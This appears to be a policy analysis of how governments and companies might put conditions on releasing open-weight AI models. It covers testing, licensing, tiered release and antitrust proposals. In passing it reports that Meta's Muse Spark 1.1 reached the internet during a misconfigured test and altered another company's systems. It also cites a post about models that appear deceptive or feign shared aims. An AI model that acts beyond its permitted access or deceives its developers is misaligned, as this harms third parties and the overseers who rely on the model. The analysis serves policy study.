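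Hugging Face does not treat the incident as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This is good advice under almost any release rule, because a company can prepare with models that are already public. The incident shows that a capable open-weight model can be very useful to defenders, but it can't show that publishing one helps defenders more than attackers, because that depends on what each side does with it.

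Cyber defenders often need other things more than a better model. Cairncross said in September that AI was exposing security problems that "have gone unaddressed for decades", such as old systems and devices that their makers no longer support. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which is otherwise wary of Anthropic's motives, points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Publishing a model gives both sides the same tool, but the attacker can often use it sooner.

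#### Amodei's answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July, the day K3's weights came out. In *Our position on open-weights models*, he wrote that the company had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

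He proposed instead that the United States keep advanced chips out of China and crack down on large-scale distillation. He also wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He thought they would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons would threaten it too.

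Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using ordinary materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. That programme was very fast by historical standards. The first vaccine was authorised about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, but manufacturing enough doses and vaccinating people took much longer. A better model might shorten the design stage without doing much to speed up manufacturing or vaccination.

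Techdirt called Amodei's scenario fear-mongering with little evidence behind it and compared it to an old argument about software. Critics of open-source programs warned that publishing the code would help attackers find flaws, but publishing it also meant that more people found and fixed them. The comparison is reasonable for cyberattacks, where a repair protects everyone who installs it. It works badly for biology, because people can't protect themselves from a virus by installing an update. But Techdirt is right that the evidence for the attack in Amodei's scenario is thin. No public trial has shown that a model lets people without training make a biological weapon, and Amodei himself presents this as a worry that tests should settle.

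If he is even partly right, the benefits of openness can't justify publishing a model with that ability, because defenders could not use the same model to catch up in time. Few models would need to wait for this reason. But he does not say in his post what a developer should do with a finished model before mandatory tests exist, which is the situation that worried Hall in 2024.

### Who gains from regulation

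Techdirt mainly objects that Anthropic's proposals would benefit Anthropic. It does not oppose safety testing, but argues that legally required tests can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Small developers would drop out, leaving a few closed providers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly warns that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones in the United States and give up leadership in open models to other countries. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* considers the damage to innovation and liberty a greater risk at present than the security problems.

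Techdirt is especially suspicious of the proposed crackdown on distillation. It questions whether the restriction would add anything except protection from cheaper rivals if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them. Amodei's stated reason is to slow down authoritarian governments, which testing would not do. Restricting distillation would also give defenders more time if distillation helps open-weight developers catch up sooner, a safety benefit that Techdirt overlooks. But the restriction would certainly protect Anthropic's revenue, and a government could give defenders more time in other ways.

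Every prominent party to this argument has money at stake. Anthropic has released no open-weight models, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026 as it prepared to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Cheap models that customers can run themselves threaten that valuation. Nvidia sells chips, and Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that many small developers would need chips everywhere, rather than in the few places where a few closed developers would need them. Meta can give models away to undercut its rivals because it earns its money from advertising. Microsoft, another signatory, rents customers the computers they use to run open-weight models.

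OpenAI's position is the hardest to determine. Two days before the letter came out, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter, which defends distillation as a normal technique, although the company had accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* says OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights afterwards.

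These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that anyone is wrong. Amodei's tests would apply to Claude too, and his warnings about Anthropic's own models helped bring about the restrictions that took Fable offline. It would also be odd to dismiss Anthropic's case for testing as self-interested but accept Nvidia's case for openness, when openness benefits Nvidia.

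A rule can spare small developers by exempting models below a certain capability, as Amodei and several industry proposals suggest. Very few small teams can train a model near the frontier, and if one does, the government can pay for the tests. AISI's simulated network attack cost $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2, so the computing cost of many such tests would be tiny compared with the cost of training. Sacks has mocked Amodei's idea as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

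Avoiding a bias toward closed models is harder. When a test finds a problem, a closed developer may be able to add a filter to its service and launch a week later. Since users can remove a filter from an open-weight model, its developer might have to retrain the model or keep it closed. Even a rule that treats both identically would therefore hold back open-weight models more often. The difference in risk is real, but customers would still have fewer alternatives to the closed companies. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests compensating for this by giving leading developers legal permission to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

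Capture is most likely if AI companies run the tests. Bessent has proposed an independent agency modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The agency would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could help decide whether a competitor may publish a free alternative to their products. A public testing body with its own staff and budget would take longer to set up, but it would have much less reason to refuse a release.

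## Conditions on release that can be set up sooner than a full law

Governments and companies can put conditions on the release of dangerous open-weight models without waiting for a full law. Companies can adopt voluntary conditions within weeks but can drop them just as quickly. Binding conditions can stop an unwilling developer, but most need at least a short statute and a body that can run tests. The table compares the main proposals. Its starting times are rough estimates based on how long similar measures took.

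| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | If a model fails | How soon | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment (voluntary) | A measured capability | The developer | More safeguards or a delay | Already in use | Only if they adopt it |
| Closed period before release (voluntary) | A new, highly capable model | The developer | The weights stay closed | Days | Only if they adopt it |
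| Tiered release (voluntary so far) | The risk found in tests | The developer, ideally with outside testers | Limited access or no release | Weeks to months | Only if they adopt it |
| Mandatory testing with power to block (binding) | Training computation and company size | A government agency | The agency blocks the release or fines the developer | A year or more | Those that do business in the country |
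| Licensing of weights (binding) | Computation, size or capability | A government agency | No permission to publish | Months under existing export powers, otherwise years | Not if they publish from abroad |
| Antitrust protection for open releases (binding on companies that accept it) | A release schedule | Independent evaluators | The weights stay closed | A year or more | No |

### If-then commitments

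An if-then commitment ties a duty to a measured capability instead of a date. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the basic form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment if needed. For an open-weight model, X might be completing a simulated attack on a company network, and Y might be safeguards that survive further training. Nobody has shown that such safeguards work against cyberattacks, so in practice this commitment would mean keeping the weights closed.

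According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), people who disagree about forecasts can accept the same commitment, because they only have to agree that certain situations would call for certain precautions, not that major risks are imminent. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar by early 2025. Most discussion at the time concerned voluntary commitments, but a legislature could write the same conditions into law.

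The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers have already passed the point where they should have stopped. It lists conditions that someone might have set in 2020 for pausing AI development, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims, and claims that models have now met or nearly met all of them. The list is a guess about what people would have written, and nobody had promised to follow it. But the post identifies a real weakness in that a capability that sounded alarming in advance may seem ordinary once it arrives, and a company that sets its own threshold can raise it. A commitment is therefore more credible if the company publishes the threshold beforehand and lets someone else judge whether a model has reached it.

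### A closed period before publication

A developer can offer a new model as an online service first and publish the weights later. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, say that selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings before the company opened its service more widely, and that the company released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. SmarterX reports that Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has proposed a similar path from a monitored service to full release, with access widening only when the evidence supports it.

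A closed period, when the developer offers the model only as a service, reduces the benefits lost by waiting. In the earlier example of a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, testing for a year before publishing was worth 9. If a service brought the full benefits during that year without any harm, the total would be 19. The real figure would be lower because some people would misuse the service, and a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company couldn't use it.

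A closed period offers more protection if it ends with a test result instead of a date, and if someone outside the company checks the result. Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching the service. If testers had found a serious fault on the tenth day, the company would have had to break a public promise or publish anyway. Z.AI also announced a two-week period and decided for itself when the tests were complete.

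Another option is to release open weights only for models less capable than the best closed models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved its open-weight gpt-oss models partly on this ground, two days before it released the stronger GPT-5. The article objects that speculative risks are a poor reason to keep the best models behind paywalls, and warns of "a new form of digital feudalism".

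A more basic problem is that the rule measures how far a model is behind the frontier, not how much harm it could do. An open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would probably be behind the frontier by the time it was ready, but it could still be good enough at cyberattacks to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level.

### Tiered release and stricter margins for open weights

A tiered scheme gives more people access to a model as the evidence of its safety improves. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes leaving most models open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they do for medical data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with the model in an isolated sandbox without receiving the weights.

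Sandboxes are safer than approved downloads because one leaked copy is enough to make a model public. In early 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. A leak of medical records can't be undone either, but most people who obtain a leaked model can use it at once.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones in the framework that Z.AI and Concordia AI published in November 2026. A developer can publish a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model needs restricted or gradual access, such as through a hosted service or for approved researchers only. If a model is red, the developer suspends its release and evaluates the model again.

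The framework sets a stricter margin for open-weight models than for closed ones, because everyone from hobbyists to well-funded attackers can use published weights in settings the developer never considered. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a skilled attacker could get out of it after further training, rather than by how it behaves on release day. They also take society's defences into account, so a model rated red today might be rated yellow in two years if software companies and hospitals have become harder to attack.

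Z.AI's support for a stricter margin is better evidence of agreement than similar advice from Anthropic would be, because Z.AI is an open-weight developer with a commercial interest in loose rules for open releases. But the framework is voluntary and does not specify how much stricter the margin should be. It relies on developers making "a holistic judgment", so two companies could follow it in good faith and put the same model in different zones.

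It is also unclear how a yellow model could become safe to publish, since precautions like identity checks and filters no longer apply once the model is published. The developer would have to wait until the risk itself fell, which could happen if defences improved, someone found a safeguard that attackers couldn't remove, or an equally capable model was already public.

### One model from first test to decision

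Suppose a tiered scheme tests models with a simulated attack on a company network. A developer may not publish a model's weights if a modified version of the model succeeds in more than 30% of attempts. For a hosted model, the limit is 60%.

The testers first run the model as the developer built it. It refuses to attack and completes none of its ten attempts. After they train it further to remove the refusals and give it better hacking tools, it succeeds in 4 of 10. The model appears to fail the test, but with only ten attempts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The testers therefore bring the total to 100 attempts. The model succeeds in 40, which narrows the plausible range to about 30–50%. If each attempt cost $46, as AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, the 90 extra attempts would cost about $4,100.

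The model exceeds the limit for publication but not the one for hosting. The testers also check its marginal risk by comparing it with the best open-weight model already available, which succeeds in 10% of attempts. Publishing this one would make such attacks much easier. They put it in the middle tier, which allows the developer to sell access and give security companies early use but requires it to keep the weights closed.

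In September the testers re-examine the model. If the developer has retrained it, they repeat the tests. If a foreign rival has published a model that succeeds in 40% of attempts, keeping this one closed protects almost nobody, and the testers will probably let the developer publish. One company that hasn't joined the scheme can therefore undo a decision that all the members respected. If nothing has changed, someone has to refuse release again, and in a voluntary scheme this falls to the developer, which has spent three months losing customers to open-weight competitors.

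The result also depends on the testers' skill. If real attackers could get the same model to succeed in 70% of attempts, the measured 40% would be far too low. A lower limit would allow for this, but it would also hold back some harmless models.

### Mandatory testing with the power to block

A government agency could refuse instead. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law that would let the government stop or discourage the release of any model likely enough to contribute to a catastrophe. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, protect the weights from theft and have an independent evaluator review their work. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Complying with the law would not give a company immunity from liability under state law (Anthropic, 2026).

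The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The largest Chinese models, which have used about 2 × 10²⁵, would therefore be covered, but only if their developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Exempting smaller companies is reasonable for closed services, since a government could still order them to withdraw a dangerous model later. It makes less sense for open weights, because a small company's model is just as hard to recall as a large one's.

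OpenAI's plan includes a mandatory test by CAISI, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time, and CAISI has been losing staff.

A late result might be tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can still act on it, but once the weights are published, it can only be used to warn people. A rule for open-weight models should therefore keep the weights closed when a deadline passes without a result, and set some limit on how long the agency can take.

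The choice of tester also affects how soon mandatory testing could start. OpenAI's plan relies on private assessors, an industry that barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading companies to assess. Including open-weight developers would add companies to the list, but probably not enough to remove that advantage.

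A testing law could also exempt the models that most need testing. In 2024 the NTIA advised the US government to set criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights become widely available. Two years later, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly left out open-weight models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* described this as a possible sign that the administration wanted more American open-weight models.

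Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues against exempting open-weight models, using an incident with Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, the model reached the internet because Irregular, the company running the test, had misconfigured it. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after releasing the model to the public. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argues that openness is no reason to test that version less. The argument is sound, but the incident also shows that testing can itself be risky, even when an experienced outside evaluator runs it.

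Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory review for any company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States. A Chinese company with American customers would have a reason to comply, but a company that only posts its model's files on a Chinese website would not, and Americans could still download them.

### Licensing and the First Amendment

Under a licensing rule, a developer needs permission before it can publish weights, so the agency doesn't have to act to stop a release. In the United States, the quickest route would probably be the export-control powers the Commerce Department used against Fable. The department's earlier rule on model weights exempted published weights, but officials might be able to change that within months if the courts allowed it.

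The Fable case also shows the danger of licensing without published criteria. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing system, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after the model was in use. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year, so outsiders could not tell whether it was worried about safety or punishing a company it disliked.

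American courts may also treat a licence requirement for publishing weights as a restriction on speech. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and according to Lawfare, a district court held that both were speech and that the export rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban imposed before the speech occurs.

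The court relied partly on the fact that people can read source code, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law like this restricts weights because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code. Another Lawfare article argues instead that strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, should apply.

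Vagle's advice to build free-speech protections into any licensing system is sensible while the question is unsettled, because a court could otherwise strike down a system that took years to build. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The ruling required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time and to prove that the film was unprotected, and it entitled the distributor to a prompt court decision.

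Applying these protections to model weights would make licensing less cautious. If the tests were inconclusive at the deadline, the agency would have to let the developer publish. An agency that has to prove danger could work with current tests, but it would have to approve any dangerous model whose abilities those tests missed. It would also need enough staff to finish difficult tests quickly.

An American licence would not bind a developer that publishes from China. Beijing proposed an export licence in October that would apply to such developers, but its automatic approvals for open-source releases might not involve a safety test.

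### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The leading American developers have asked Congress for protection from competition law so that they can work together against theft and distillation. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute propose granting it on the condition that the developers publish open-weight models on a schedule, after independent evaluation. The aim is to win back users from Chinese developers, whose models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

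The evaluation would bind every company that accepted the protection. But a schedule puts pressure on evaluators to approve models on time. The proposal also needs models that are better than Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to rivals who want to copy the developer's best work. Gupta and colleagues accept that few models will meet all three conditions.

The companies also have to want the antitrust protection enough to accept the conditions attached to it. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Officials are sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Justice Department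 is reportedly considering new guidance. If that reassured the lawyers, the companies would get most of what they wanted without publishing anything.

Antitrust protection might still be valuable for agreements about timing. Mondaq notes that the government's 2014 guidance covers sharing technical information about cyber threats but does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or their release dates. A joint promise by developers to hold back dangerous weights would be an agreement about timing.

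### The parts that still have to be built

All of these arrangements need reliable tests, an agreed threshold and someone able to refuse release. These are parts of pre-release oversight, so a scheme can start sooner than a full law only where some of them already exist. AISI and CAISI have already run cyberattack tests on the leading open-weight models. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether the answers were right, so a scheme covering biological weapons would first need better tests.

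Thresholds are further behind. *Beyond the Binary* describes how Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk in 2025, while DeepSeek freely published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model could help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check. Experts also disagree about urgency. The paper compares reports by the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation, which both found that making a biological weapon with AI still took considerable expertise. RAND, which studied language models, was much more worried than the National Academies, which concentrated on specialised biology tools.

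Until experts agree on how much harm is acceptable, testers could compare each new model with the open-weight models already available. A developer could publish the model if it was no better at attacks than those models after testers had removed its safeguards. AISI could apply this rule to cyberattacks almost immediately. Like any test of marginal risk, the rule would allow risk to grow through a series of small increases. Testers could prevent this by comparing every model with the best one available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2026, but they would have to update the date if foreign developers' models became much better than that one.

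A binding power to refuse a release takes the longest to set up. Suppose a country that already has skilled testers, such as Britain, started work in January 2027 on a short law that did nothing except let them delay a release. If it moved as quickly as California did with SB 53, the law would be in force in January 2028. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the law would be in time for capabilities that closed models first show after about September 2027. An open-weight equivalent of Astra could be ready between January and April 2027, when only voluntary measures and existing export powers could be in place.
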